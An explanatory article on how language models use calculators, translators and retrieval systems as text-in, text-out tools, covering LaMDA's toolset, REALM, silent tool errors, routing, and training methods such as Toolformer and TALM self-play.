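# Calculators, translators and retrieval systems as text-in, text-out tools for language models

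## What is a text-in, text-out tool, and why give a language model one?

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. In the usual formal account, given in *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), the model estimates P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) given all the tokens before it. To write a sentence, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Its context is all the text it can read at that moment: the user's question, any instructions, and whatever the model has written so far. Any other information it can use is in its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusted until the predictions became good. These numbers normally don't change after training.

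A text-in, text-out tool is a program outside the language model that takes text the model writes and returns text the model reads. A calculator takes `12 * 9` and returns 108. A translator takes a phrase in one language and returns it in another. A retrieval system takes a query and returns passages or facts from a collection or the web. Google's dialogue model LaMDA had all three (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, *LaMDA*, 2022). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 textbook, traces the general idea to systems from around 2015 in which a neural network learned to run small programs.

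Other definitions are broader. *Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) counts any external module whose output ends up in the model's context, including a robotic arm. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model, where the model writes the call and its arguments. A function that plays a song and returns nothing would qualify. The narrower text-in, text-out definition is closest to the requirements in *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), which accepted any tool whose inputs and outputs could be written as text, provided there were a few examples of its use.

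### What a model lacks on its own

*MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022), which proposes routing each request to a suitable module, makes the case for tools in terms that others have largely kept. Some facts change all the time, such as today's date or the exchange rate between the dollar and the Moroccan dirham. Other facts are private, such as a company's list of clients, which was never in the training data and should not have been. Some tasks, especially arithmetic, need an exact procedure, but a language model has only a learned tendency to produce plausible digits.

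Mialon and colleagues attribute these gaps to a single cause. A language model has one fixed set of parameters and a limited context, so any knowledge missing from the context must be stored in the parameters, and storing more there takes a bigger model. Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel (2022), in *TALM*, add that memorising has drawbacks even when it works, because training data may go out of date and a large model can also memorise information its developers did not want it to.

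Some of these reasons will last longer than others. Training cannot give a model tomorrow's exchange rate or the contents of a database its developers never had, but it can narrow the gap in exact calculation. Karpas and colleagues predicted in 2022 that language models would improve at sums without ever matching the robustness of a 1970s pocket calculator, and Hallinan and colleagues still listed adding numbers among the things models often get wrong. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the current guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, gives as reasons for using tools fresh or external data, actions such as sending an email, output in a guaranteed format, and access to existing systems. But it does not mention arithmetic among them, and it describes translation as something the model can do from training alone.

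### The call loop

Suppose a language model can use a calculator. A user tells it that a theatre had sold 27 tickets and that four more people then bought two each, and asks how many the theatre has sold now.

1. The model writes a tool call. It predicts tokens as it always does, but the tokens now spell out the name of a tool and an input: `Calculator(27 + 4 * 2)`.
2. Generation stops. Software around the model watches for an agreed mark that shows the call is complete, and halts the prediction of further tokens when the mark appears.
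3. A program runs the tool. The same software takes the string `27 + 4 * 2` out of the call and hands it to the calculator, which returns `35`.
4. The tool output goes into the context. The software adds the characters `35` to the text the model can read.
5. Generation resumes. The model predicts the next token from a context that now contains 35, and writes that the theatre has sold 35 tickets.

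Implementations differ mainly in the mark that ends a call and in where the output goes. Schick and colleagues halted generation when their model produced an arrow, then inserted the result right after it. Parisi and colleagues used a short delimiter for the same purpose. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* describes an early format for Claude in which the developer had to register a call's closing tag as a stop signal, or the model could keep writing past the call. Anthropic states that the model never runs anything itself. In the current version, the developer's software receives a structured request, runs the operation and sends the result back in the next message.

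Hallinan and colleagues put the loop into symbols, and their notation is worth having because it shows exactly what the model gets. Each tool is a set of four things, tᵢ = {nᵢ, dᵢ, pᵢ, eᵢ}: a name, a description, an optional list of parameters, and the executable program. Given a user's question q, the model M samples a text s from

P_M(s | q, (n₁, d₁, p₁), …, (nₙ, dₙ, pₙ)).

If s contains a call c to tool i, the surrounding system computes the result rᵢ = eᵢ(argsᵢ). The model then continues by sampling from P_M(s′ | q, T, c, rᵢ), where T stands for the available tools. If it writes another call, the process repeats.

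### What opacity buys

The first formula does not include the programs e₁, …, eₙ. The model's prediction depends on the tools' names, descriptions and parameters, and later on the result, but never on the code that produces the result. A tool is therefore a black box to the model, which has access only to the tool's input and output. A calculator is a black box to the model that calls it even if the programmer who wrote it knows how it works.

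This arrangement makes tools easy to exchange. Anyone can put a new program behind the name `Calculator`, and as long as it accepts the same kind of string and returns the same kind of string, nobody has to retrain the calculator or any other tool. In the design of Karpas and colleagues each module stands alone, so adding one cannot damage the others; only the router, the component that picks a module and extracts its input, needs further training. Many current systems skip even that step, because the model reads the description of a new tool in its context. The Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to tools, works this way. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the relevant part of its specification, a server supplies a list of tools on request, each with a name, a description and a formal schema of its inputs, and the list may change over time. (The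 protocol also lets tools return images and audio, so it has outgrown pure text.)

A black-box tool also doesn't have to be differentiable. Developers train a neural network by measuring the error in its output and then working out, for each parameter, how a tiny increase would change that error. This rate of change is a derivative, and backpropagation computes it by working backwards through every operation between the parameter and the error. An operation is differentiable if it has such a rate of change. Reading the string `27 + 4 * 2` is not differentiable, because one can replace the 4 with a 5, but there is no character a thousandth of the way from 4 to 5. The same is true of a database lookup or a web search. A text interface avoids this problem because developers train the model on text that contains calls and results, without backpropagating through the tool.

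A tool can be a neural network and still exchange only text with the main model. The translator that Schick and colleagues used was a language model with 600 million parameters, but the main model only sent it a phrase and got a translated phrase back.

The drawback is that the model depends on the tool's description. Hallinan and colleagues distinguish two ways the description can be inadequate. Sometimes the tool behaves in a regular way that someone could document, but the documentation is wrong or missing, as with an old company system whose quirks only its long-serving staff know. A better description fixes this. In other cases, the behaviour is too complicated to describe. A search engine takes a plain string, but even its makers cannot predict how it will rank the results for every query.

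### Retrieval that learns together with the model

The alternative is to open the box and train what is inside. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) did this in *REALM*, a system that joins a language model to a retriever, the component that finds documents. Their model fills in blanked-out words rather than continuing a text, but the principle carries over. Given a sentence x with a gap, the retriever assigns each document z in a large collection a probability p(z | x), and the model predicts the missing words y with the help of that document. The overall probability of the right answer is

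p(y | x) = Σ p(y | z, x) · p(z | x), summed over all documents z.

The retriever represents the sentence and each document as vectors, lists of numbers, and scores a document by the inner product of the two. Vectors, unlike characters, can change by tiny amounts. The whole chain is therefore differentiable, and the error in the predicted word passes back through the model into the retriever. Guu and colleagues show that each training step pushes the score of a document up or down in proportion to

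r(z) = [p(y | z, x) / p(y | x) − 1] · p(z | x).

Suppose the right word has an average probability of 0.2 over the documents, and the retriever gives one document a probability of 0.1. If the word's probability with that document is 0.5, then r is (2.5 − 1) × 0.1 = 0.15 and the document's score rises. If the word's probability is only 0.1, r is −0.05 and the score falls. Nobody has to label which documents are relevant. For the gap in "the ___ at the top of the pyramid", a passage about the pyramidion gets a higher score because it makes the missing word easier to guess.

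This training tunes the retriever to the needs of one model, which no black-box search engine offers, but it takes a lot of computation. Every update to the retriever's parameters makes the stored document vectors slightly out of date, so Guu and colleagues had to recompute them for the whole collection every few hundred training steps. Training could also stall at the start, because if the first retrievals are useless, the model learns to ignore them and the retriever gets no useful signal. They avoided this by first training the retriever separately. The method also requires access to the retriever's parameters, which rules out a public search engine, and a differentiable path through the tool, which rules out a calculator. Thoppilan and colleagues drew the same contrast between LaMDA, which learns to use an intermediate tool, and REALM and similar systems, in which the models themselves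 index and rank the sources.

*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) describes REALM as one of the first systems to build retrieval into pretraining, and names Atlas as one of its successors. A model with built-in retrieval can also serve as a text-in, text-out tool for another model. Schick and colleagues used Atlas this way to answer questions, and the model calling it exchanged only text with it.

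### Errors that announce themselves and errors that do not

When a tool fails, the model may receive an explicit error, such as a message from the software that the calculator's request timed out. A silent error is a well-formed tool output that is wrong but carries no warning. For example, the calculator might answer `27 + 4 * 2` with 37 instead of 35.

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, made this distinction central to the study of tool errors, and later definitions follow it closely. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, calls the two kinds loud and quiet. A timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter are loud because each gives the model an error message. In a quiet failure, the call succeeds and returns a value of the expected type and shape, but a number is off by 20 to 60 percent, for example, or a list is missing an item.

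Current interfaces have a formal way to report explicit errors. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool that fails returns a message with the flag `isError` set to true, and the message should reach the model so that it can try again. For example, a tool that rejects a date might explain that the departure must be in the future. Bad inputs like this were once treated as protocol errors, which a model might never see. The proposal *1303 input validation errors as tool execution errors* moved them into the model's context so that it could correct the call. A silent error arrives with the flag set to false, because the software detected no failure.

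An error message, or the lack of one, doesn't show whether the model or the tool made a mistake. Sun and colleagues list three conditions for a correct output: the input is accurate, the surrounding information is correct and sufficient, and the tool itself works. In the theatre ticket example, if the model writes `27 + 4 x 2`, with a letter in place of the multiplication sign, a strict calculator will return an error message. If the model writes `(27 + 4) * 2`, the calculator returns 62 with no error message. The calculator has worked correctly in both cases, and the mistake is the model's. The tool is at fault only if the model writes the correct expression and receives a wrong value, such as 37 instead of 35. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, uses the term "silent error" only for wrong values of this last kind and excludes failures that arise purely in the model's own reasoning.

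It can be hard to tell which part failed, because a call often passes through several layers of software. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the tool collection ToolUniverse, treats a silent failure as a property of the whole chain from the model through the connecting code to the tool. For example, a database might return forty correct records, but the connecting code might pass on only the first ten. The model would then receive an incomplete answer even though its query and the database were both fine.

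A tool's output can be wrong without doing harm. Sun and colleagues measure the distance d(o, o*) between the output o and the ideal output o*, and treat an error as critical only when that distance exceeds a threshold ε beyond which the final result gets worse. The calculator in *Toolformer* rounds to two decimal places, so it returns 0.29 for 400 divided by 1,400, although the true value is about 0.2857. The rounded figure is good enough for a sentence that reports 29 percent, but multiplying it by 1,400 gives 406 people instead of 400.

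## How did LaMDA's toolset work?

LaMDA was a family of dialogue models that Google described in a paper and a blog post in January 2022. The largest had 137 billion parameters. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, it learned to predict the next token in 1.56 trillion words of dialogue and web text. This produced a fluent model that often made things up. Thoppilan and colleagues write that such a model, given the opening sentences of a news article, continues in a brisk journalistic style with confident statements unconnected to any source.

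Google trained LaMDA further on examples from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Some of these examples taught LaMDA to look up its own claims in a toolset (TS).

### One string in, a list of strings out

LaMDA's toolset, TS, contained a calculator, a translator and a retrieval system. TS and each tool in it took one string and returned a list of strings. Given "135+7721", the calculator returned ["7856"]. Given "hello in French", the translator could return ["Bonjour"]. Given "How old is Rafael Nadal?", the retrieval system could return ["Rafael Nadal / Age / 35"]. The retrieval system could also return snippets of text from the open web, with their URLs.

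LaMDA did not specify which tool it wanted. TS gave every string to all three tools, and any tool that could not parse the string (read it as a valid input) returned an empty list. The calculator, for example, could not parse the question about Nadal. TS then joined the lists in a fixed order: calculator, translator, retrieval system. If C, T and R stand for the three tools, s for the string and + for joining lists end to end, then

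TS(s) = C(s) + T(s) + R(s).

If the translator also rejects the question about Nadal, the joined list is [] + [] + ["Rafael Nadal / Age / 35"], which contains just the one record. For "135+7721", the string "7856" comes first, followed by anything the retrieval system finds for the same characters. An empty list does not appear in the joined result, whatever the reason it was empty.

### Drafting first, checking afterwards

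LaMDA consulted TS only after it had drafted a reply. Thoppilan and colleagues call the two phases Base and Research, although a single model did both jobs. The same model also acted as its own judge. It dropped candidate replies that it predicted raters would find unsafe, and it ranked the others by the score

3 · P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting),

where each P is the model's estimate of the probability that raters would give the reply that label.

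The Research phase consisted of two tasks that LaMDA had learned separately. In the first, the model read the conversation and the draft, and wrote a query. For the draft "He is 31 years old right now", about Rafael Nadal, it would write "TS, Rafael Nadal's age". In the second, it read the conversation, the draft, the query and a snippet the toolset had returned. It then either used the snippet to rewrite the draft, as in "User, He is 35 years old right now", or wrote another query, such as "TS, Rafael Nadal's favorite song".

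The software around the model checked the first word of each output and sent the rest to the toolset if that word was "TS", or to the person in the conversation if it was "User". No hand-written rule determined when to search or when to stop, since both depended on which word the model predicted first. Because a model could go on predicting "TS" forever, the engineers capped the number of queries. The cap was adjustable, and it was four in the example that Thoppilan and colleagues work through.

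LaMDA drafted a response before looking anything up, while some other dialogue systems of the time put search results into the context before the model wrote anything. Drafting first kept training for factual accuracy from undoing earlier training for quality and safety. But it also meant that LaMDA looked up what it had just claimed, which was not always what the user had asked. A vague draft would give it little to look up, even if the question had a definite answer.

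### Miró and Gascoigne

In the paper's main example, one of LaMDA's developers asks it what it thinks of Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures. LaMDA's draft answer praises her work, especially the later pieces, and adds that she was one of the artists who inspired Joan Miró. That plausible-sounding claim is false, because Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s.

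LaMDA then writes the query "TS, Miró and Gascoigne". TS returns a snippet from an online gallery catalogue, which describes Gascoigne's life as an inspiration to people who can only take up their calling late. The snippet does not mention Miró. LaMDA repeats the query and gets the second-ranked snippet, which comes from the same page. According to this snippet, Gascoigne practised avant-garde ikebana, the Japanese art of flower arrangement, before she turned to sculpture. LaMDA's next output starts with "User" and is the final reply. It calls her life inspiring, mentions the flower arranging and links to the catalogue page, but leaves out the claim about Miró. LaMDA has used two of its four queries.

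LaMDA dropped the false claim because the snippets didn't support it. They didn't show that it was false, since neither gives Miró's dates or discusses who influenced him. LaMDA could have dropped a true claim in the same way if the snippets didn't mention it. This is a reasonable policy for a chatbot making small talk about art, since an unsupported remark is easy to replace. It works less well when the user needs an answer to the original question.

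TS produced a list, but in this dialogue the model read one snippet per query and repeated the query to get the next result. If LaMDA always worked this way, a cap of four queries meant that it could read at most four snippets before it had to reply.

### Learning from people who used the same tools

Before training LaMDA to use its toolset, Thoppilan and colleagues had crowdworkers hold information-seeking conversations with each other. The workers made well-supported claims more often when they had access to the toolset. The researchers then planned to have LaMDA imitate people using it.

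The main training set had 40,000 annotated turns from 4,000 dialogues. A crowdworker either talked to LaMDA or went through an earlier dialogue turn by turn, and checked whether each of LaMDA's statements contained a claim that might need a source, whether the claim was about something other than the character LaMDA was playing ("I baked three cakes last week" needs no source), and whether it went beyond common sense. If the answer to any of these was no, the worker marked the statement as good. Otherwise the worker typed queries into TS, read the results, and could rewrite the statement so that it contained well-sourced claims, with web addresses for anything from the open web. The queries served as examples for LaMDA's first task, and the rewritten statements for its second.

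The crowdworkers used the same text-in, text-out service that LaMDA would use later. This was a sensible precaution because a worker with an ordinary browser might have relied on a photograph, a map or the rest of an article, and LaMDA would then have learned to imitate corrections that it could not have worked out from its own snippets.

LaMDA learned to rank its own attempts from another 9,000 turns across 1,000 dialogues, in which crowdworkers labelled the model's queries and rewrites as correct or incorrect. All the human-annotated data, including the data for quality and safety, came to less than 0.001% of the pre-training data.

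### How well it worked

For the evaluation, LaMDA replied to 784 dialogue turns on various topics from the existing collection *Wizard of Wikipedia*. Three crowdworkers decided by majority vote whether each reply made claims about the outside world and whether a known source supported them. The largest LaMDA scored 73.2% on groundedness, the share of replies making such claims that known sources supported. It gave web addresses for its sources in 65% of the replies that called for them, a measure called citation accuracy.

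Thoppilan and colleagues also report informativeness, which divides the same count of supported replies by the number of all replies, including those like "That's a great idea" that make no claim.

| Largest model (137 billion parameters) | Groundedness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| With quality and safety training | 67.9% | 50.5% |
| With tool training as well (the full LaMDA) | 73.2% | 62.3% |

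Groundedness rose by 15.3 points in total, but ten of those points came from the quality and safety training, before the model had learned to use any tool, and tool training added the other 5.3. Dividing informativeness by groundedness gives the share of replies that made claims at all, which tool training raised from about 74% to 85%. Tool training made LaMDA much more informative but did little to stop it from making unsupported claims. Out of 784 replies, the number with supported claims rose from roughly 396 to 488, while the number with unsupported claims fell from roughly 187 to 179.

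Even the gain of 5.3 points may not be due entirely to the tools. The last stage of training also showed LaMDA thousands of replies that people had carefully rewritten, which could have improved its own replies even when it ran no queries. Thoppilan and colleagues report no test of the finished model with TS switched off, which would have separated the two effects. The extra training had little effect on sensibleness, which fell from 92.8% to 92.3%, or on safety, which rose from 94.6% to 95.2%.

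Further training also partly made up for a model's smaller size. A LaMDA with 8 billion parameters reached 64.6% groundedness after the full training, while a model 17 times larger reached 57.9% with only pre-training.

Crowdworkers with access to the retrieval tools still scored far higher than LaMDA on both measures, but LaMDA was more informative than crowdworkers without the tools. The crowdworkers had little training and no incentive to write especially good replies, so neither comparison was very demanding. In a separate test, LaMDA played Mount Everest and answered questions about the mountain. About 30% of its replies contained facts that raters could not trace to a known source.

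#### Groundedness and truth

In the blog post about LaMDA, Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that grounding does not guarantee factual accuracy, but allows users to judge a reply by the reliability of its source. If the source is wrong, a reply that copies it faithfully is wrong too. The raters' instructions had a similar limitation. Raters were supposed to check each factual claim with a retrieval tool and answer "No" if the information was not the general consensus in search results, so they could reject a true but little-known fact or accept a popular error.

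LaMDA can cite a source and still give a wrong answer. In one sample dialogue, a user asks how many apples are left after giving away 18,371 of 184,624. LaMDA answers 6 and links to a page on a homework-help site, but the correct answer is 166,253.

#### Two tools without scores

Thoppilan and colleagues did not measure the calculator or the translator separately. Their metrics apply to whole replies, and general conversations would seldom require arithmetic or translation. The 73.2% figure is therefore mostly evidence about the retrieval system.

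The remaining evidence is a handful of sample dialogues. Just before the question about apples, the same user asks for 1736271+284617183, and LaMDA correctly answers 286,353,454. The difference between the two questions is probably their form. The first was already an expression that a calculator could parse. For the second, the model had to turn a word problem into `184624-18371`, and the link to the homework site suggests that it sent the toolset words instead, which only the retrieval system could use. In the one sample that involves translation, LaMDA tells a short story in French and then retells it in German and English without calling the translator or any other tool.

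In a separate experiment, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) came closest to measuring a calculator's value to LaMDA. For *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they had LaMDA write out its reasoning on mathematical word problems, then ran a small program over the finished text that recalculated each equation and carried the corrected results into later ones. LaMDA did not call this program or read its output, so the program was not a tool in the sense that TS was. It raised LaMDA's accuracy from 14.3% to 17.8% on GSM8K, a set of multi-step grade-school problems, and from 57.9% to 69.3% on MAWPS, a set with many easier problems. Wei and colleagues also read 50 of LaMDA's wrong solutions to GSM8K and found that in 54% of them the model had seriously misunderstood the problem or reasoned incoherently. A calculator cannot correct such errors, which helps explain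 the small gain on GSM8K.

### Sending a string to every tool, or naming one

The toolset gave each string to every tool, so LaMDA never had to choose between them and could not pick the wrong one or misspell its name. In effect, the form of the string determined which tool was useful, since only a calculator can do much with "135+7721". Engineers could also add a fourth tool without changing how the model wrote its queries.

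The weakness of this design is that a tool can respond to a query meant for another tool. In a hypothetical example, a user asks about a football season and LaMDA sends TS the query "2020-2021". The retrieval system looks for pages about those years, but the calculator can also parse the string as a subtraction and return "-1". The calculator's output comes first in the joined list, so "-1" appears before the retrieval results. If the model reads one string per query, as in the Gascoigne dialogue, it sees only "-1" and has to send another query to find out about the football season. The translator could cause a similar problem. A user who asks for "songs in French" wants music, but a translator that accepts "hello in French" might well return "chansons".

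A more specific query would avoid the first problem, because no calculator can parse "2020-2021 league winner". The fixed order puts the strictest tool first, which makes some sense, although Thoppilan and colleagues give no reason for it. Few strings are valid sums, so when the calculator returns something, it is usually relevant. A search engine returns something for almost any query, so if its results came first, they would push the answer to every sum down the list.

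The usual alternative is for the model to name the tool it is calling. *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations* (2025) uses this method with the same three kinds of tool as LaMDA. The model is instructed to write a tool's name followed by a query in square brackets. The instructions also specify what each tool takes as input: a formula for the calculator, a short keyword for the Wikipedia search, and a sentence for the translator. The football query becomes `WikipediaSearch[2020-2021]`, so the calculator never receives it. Naming the tool also allows each one to take different kinds of input. The translator in *GEAR* (2023) takes the text and the target language separately, so "in French" doesn't have to be identified as either an instruction or part of the phrase. The translator in Schick and colleagues' system needs only the phrase because it always translates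 into English.

A third option is to let a router choose the tool, as in the design by Karpas and colleagues, where requests that match no tool go to the language model. Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, compared a router with a model that read descriptions of the tools and wrote the call itself. They used Phi-4-mini, a small model with 3.8 billion parameters, on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card. The 100 test questions were split equally among arithmetic, algebra, logic and word problems. Both arrangements could use the same solvers, which give exact answers, for the first three kinds. The router reduced each question to a pattern of word types, such as command, number and operator, and used the pattern to choose a solver, leaving only the word problems to the language model.

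The system answered 78.0% of the questions correctly with the router and 58.7% when the model named the tool. (The router's score rose to 98.3% when the model had 512 tokens instead of 30 to reason about each word problem, but that gain did not come from routing.) The model's main mistakes in naming tools were failing to call the solver on many logic questions and writing algebra calls that the software could not read. It still got 95% right on plain arithmetic, which needed only a simple calculator.

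This is decent evidence that very small models are bad at writing tool calls, but weaker evidence that routers are better in general. The four kinds of question came from datasets with very different styles, and hand-written rules also sorted them perfectly. Larger models probably write fewer malformed calls. A router that reads only the question also has to choose where to send it before any work has begun. In the system that Sadhu and colleagues built, a word problem goes to the language model and never gets a calculator partway through, when one would be useful. LaMDA, by contrast, could send a new query after each snippet.

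Sending a string to every tool handles one kind of mistake better than choosing a single tool. If a router mistakes "2020-2021" for a sum, or a model writes `Calculator[2020-2021]`, the only result is -1. With LaMDA's toolset (TS), the right passage is still in the list, a place or two further down. The drawbacks are that the retrieval system has to run a search for every sum and the model has more irrelevant text to read.

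The risk that a tool will parse a query meant for another is small with three tools, but it grows with the number of tools. Suppose that each tool has a 2% chance of parsing a query not meant for it, independently of the others. With two such tools, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. With fifty, it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The design also depends on the tools doing nothing except returning text. A translator can harmlessly try a string meant for a calculator, but a program that sends emails or makes payments should run only when the model calls it by name.

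## How does a model learn to write a call and use the reply?

LaMDA learned to use its toolset from queries and corrections that crowdworkers wrote, and each new tool would have needed more of them. Most later methods use examples that take less work to collect, drawn either from existing worked solutions or from the model's own attempts. Either way, the model has to learn both how to write a call that the tool can run and how to continue the text once the tool's output is in its context, though some methods teach only the first.

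### Worked solutions with the sums marked

GSM8K, one of the problem sets on which Wei and colleagues tested LaMDA, came with material for training a model to use a calculator. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) published its 8,500 problems with written solutions that mark calculations in double angle brackets, as in `Natalia sold 48/2 = <<48/2=24>>24 clips in May`. Human contractors wrote the solutions, and a mixture of fixed rules and a fine-tuned language model added the marks afterwards. The marks were hardly ever wrong, but the rules often missed lines that contained a calculation.

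During training, an annotation such as `<<48/2=24>>` is ordinary text, and the model learns to predict all of it, including the 24. The calculator runs only at test time. Once the model has written `<<48/2=`, software evaluates `48/2` and overwrites the model's next tokens with the result. The model then copies 24 into the sentence, because it was trained on thousands of solutions that repeat the result right after the brackets. If the calculation crashes or takes too long, the software skips it and the model writes its own number, with no sign that anything has failed.

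The calculator helps only if the model writes a meaningful expression. In one sample problem, Jeff and Brad split 100 dollars, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. A model with 175 billion parameters correctly reached 5x = 100, but then wrote `<<25=` instead of `<<100/5=`. The calculator returned 25, and the model concluded that Jeff gets all 100 dollars.

Cobbe and colleagues report that the calculator used for all their results also had minor bugs, which lowered scores by less than 1% in most experiments. Fixing them raised performance by about 1% with the full training set and verification, in which a second model picks the best of 100 attempted solutions. A loss of that size is easy to overlook, because calculator errors and model errors look the same in the final score.

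Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues extended the approach to more than 300,000 solutions in *CALC-X and CALCFORMERS* (2023). They converted GSM8K and several other collections into one format, with one pair of tags around the call and another around the output. Models trained on the converted solutions got about twice as many problems right as the same models trained on the originals. For example, the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter model rose from 19.2% to 39.6% on GSM8K, and from 16.0% to 49.0% on MAWPS, which the researchers had kept out of the training data.

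The exception was AQuA-RAT, a collection whose solutions are written in free-form English. The conversion software found an average of only 1.6 calculations per solution, and two of the three models trained on the data gained almost nothing on its test questions. Kadlčík and colleagues attributed this to the sparse examples, which led the models to use the calculator inconsistently.

### A router that extracts the sum

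The router that Karpas and colleagues built has a smaller job. It must extract the numbers and the operation for the calculator from a question such as "How much is 58 plus 12". It is trained on questions paired with the right expressions, which software can generate in any quantity from a few handwritten templates. The researchers left the 7 billion parameters of their language model unchanged and trained only ten extra vectors that go in front of every question.

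After training on one-digit sums alone, the system correctly answered every addition problem with numbers of up to nine digits. Its multiplication was almost as accurate, dropping only to 98% on six-digit numbers. GPT-3, adding without a calculator, fell from 100% accuracy on two-digit numbers to 25.5% on four-digit numbers and 9.3% on five-digit numbers. The difference makes sense because copying a long number into a call is much the same task as copying a short one, while adding long numbers takes more steps.

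Other changes reduced accuracy more. A router trained on numbers written as digits got only 15.6% of test questions right when the numbers were spelled out as words. Training on words and testing on digits gave 98.7% accuracy. A router trained on addition did well on subtraction (96%) and multiplication (97%) but got only 47.7% of divisions right, and one trained on division got 23% of multiplications right. Changing the wording of the question had less effect, except for one template that was not phrased as a question. Accuracy on divisions in that template averaged 72.7% and varied widely between training runs.

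The calculator did the arithmetic, so all of these errors come from the extraction. Karpas and colleagues conclude that reliable extraction is practical but needs rigorous testing for each module. A developer who varied only the number of digits in these tests would have seen a perfect score and missed the failure on number words.

### Self-play from a few demonstrations

Marked solutions and templates suit arithmetic, but nobody has a ready-made collection of good search queries. Researchers often do have a large set of questions with known answers, and Parisi and colleagues used one to turn a few demonstrations into many. Their method, which they call self-play, starts with a task set of questions x and answers y, and a much smaller tool-use set that also contains the tool input t and the tool output r for each question.

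1. Fine-tune the model on the tool-use set. Training maximises P(t | x) · P(y | x, t, r), the probability of the demonstrated tool input given the question, times the probability of the answer given everything before it.
2. For each question in the task set, let the model write tool inputs at random, with up to 600 attempts per question.
3. Run the tool on each input, add the result to the text and let the model write an answer.
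4. If the answer is close enough to the known one, add the whole sequence to the tool-use set.
5. Start again from step 1 with the larger set.

Training on the first factor in step 1 teaches the model to write calls, and training on the second teaches it to use the reply. The formula has no factor for r, so the model doesn't learn to predict the tool's output, whereas the GSM8K models did.

On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, Parisi and colleagues started from 150 demonstrations and ran two rounds. The resulting 220-million-parameter model beat a 3-billion-parameter model without tools. The comparison is somewhat tilted toward the small model, since its retrieval system searched only Wikipedia passages that the dataset's creators had selected for containing the answers. The small model also worked with a public search engine in the few examples that the researchers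 show. Asked what Wordle is, it described the online game, while the model without tools answered "a word generator".

For math word problems, the tool was a program that evaluates formulas, and the method started from about 2,000 demonstrations. Accuracy rose with each of three rounds of self-play. In one example with unusually large numbers, a car travels 2,450 miles at 535 miles per hour. The model with the tool correctly gave 4.58 hours, while the model without it gave 8.5.

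Step 4 is the weak point because it checks the answer but not the call. If the model can name the capital of France without retrieval, it can send the retrieval system a useless query, make no use of the result and still answer correctly. The useless query then becomes a training example.

### Keeping the calls that make the text easier to predict

Toolformer, the model that Schick and colleagues trained, learns from ordinary web pages and doesn't need questions with known answers. A call counts as useful if its result helps the model predict the words that come next on the page.

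The procedure begins with a prompt containing a few human-written examples of calls to one tool. Given this prompt and a web page, the model, not yet fine-tuned, proposes places for a call and writes several candidates for each. Software runs every candidate and collects the results, and a filter selects which calls to keep. The researchers then insert the selected calls and their results into the pages and fine-tune the model on the new text.

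The filter uses the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a text. If the model gives the next token a probability p, the loss for that token is −log p. It is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. For a call at position i, Schick and colleagues compute the weighted loss over the tokens that follow,

L(z) = −Σ wⱼ₋ᵢ · log p(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁), summed over j = i, i + 1, …,

where z is some extra text placed in front of the page. The weights fall from 1/3 for the first token to 1/15 for the fifth and are zero after that, so a result has to help almost immediately. The filter then compares two quantities:

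L⁺ = L(call with its result)

L⁻ = the smaller of L(nothing) and L(call without its result).

It keeps the call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold. L⁻ includes the second option because the question alone can be a hint. A call for the length of the Nile makes a number of kilometres more likely even if no answer comes back, and that effect should not be counted as a benefit of the tool's answer.

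The score L⁻ − L⁺ is a weighted average of differences between logarithms, so a score of s means that the result multiplied the typical probability of the next five tokens by eˢ. For a page that gives the Nile's length as 6,853 kilometres, the call that asks for this length scored 2.08. Since e²·⁰⁸ is about 8, a typical probability of 0.1 without the result would rise to 0.8 with it.

The threshold was 1.0 for most tools, but the researchers lowered it to 0.5 for the calculator and the translator, which produced few usable calls. The last column below shows the researchers' own judgement of some examples.

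| Call | Tool output | Score | Threshold | Passes? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering: length of the Nile | 6,853 km | 2.08 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Wikipedia search: "Fast train success" | A passage about a pop single | 0.92 | 1.0 | No | No |
| Translator: "Os Melhores Escolas em Jersey" | The Best Schools in Jersey | 0.70 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Calendar, on a page about an Easter egg hunt | Friday, April 19, 2013 | 0.33 | 1.0 | No | Yes |
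| Calculator: 85 / 23 | 3.70 | −0.02 | 0.5 | No | No |

The "fast train" search came from an advertisement urging readers to catch a "fast train to success". The passage about the single was unrelated to the advertisement, but it made the next words two and a half times as likely and only just missed the threshold. The calculation 85/23 came from a medical text about "85 patients (23%)", which doesn't go on to mention the result. The filter works well on the whole, but it measures how much a reply helps predict the next words, which is only a rough guide to whether the reply is useful.

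It is also wasteful, since more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls. Later researchers often had a stronger model write the examples instead. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this development from Toolformer to ToolAlpaca, which trained small models on demonstrations from larger ones, and APIGen, which runs the generated calls to check them.

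#### Results for each tool

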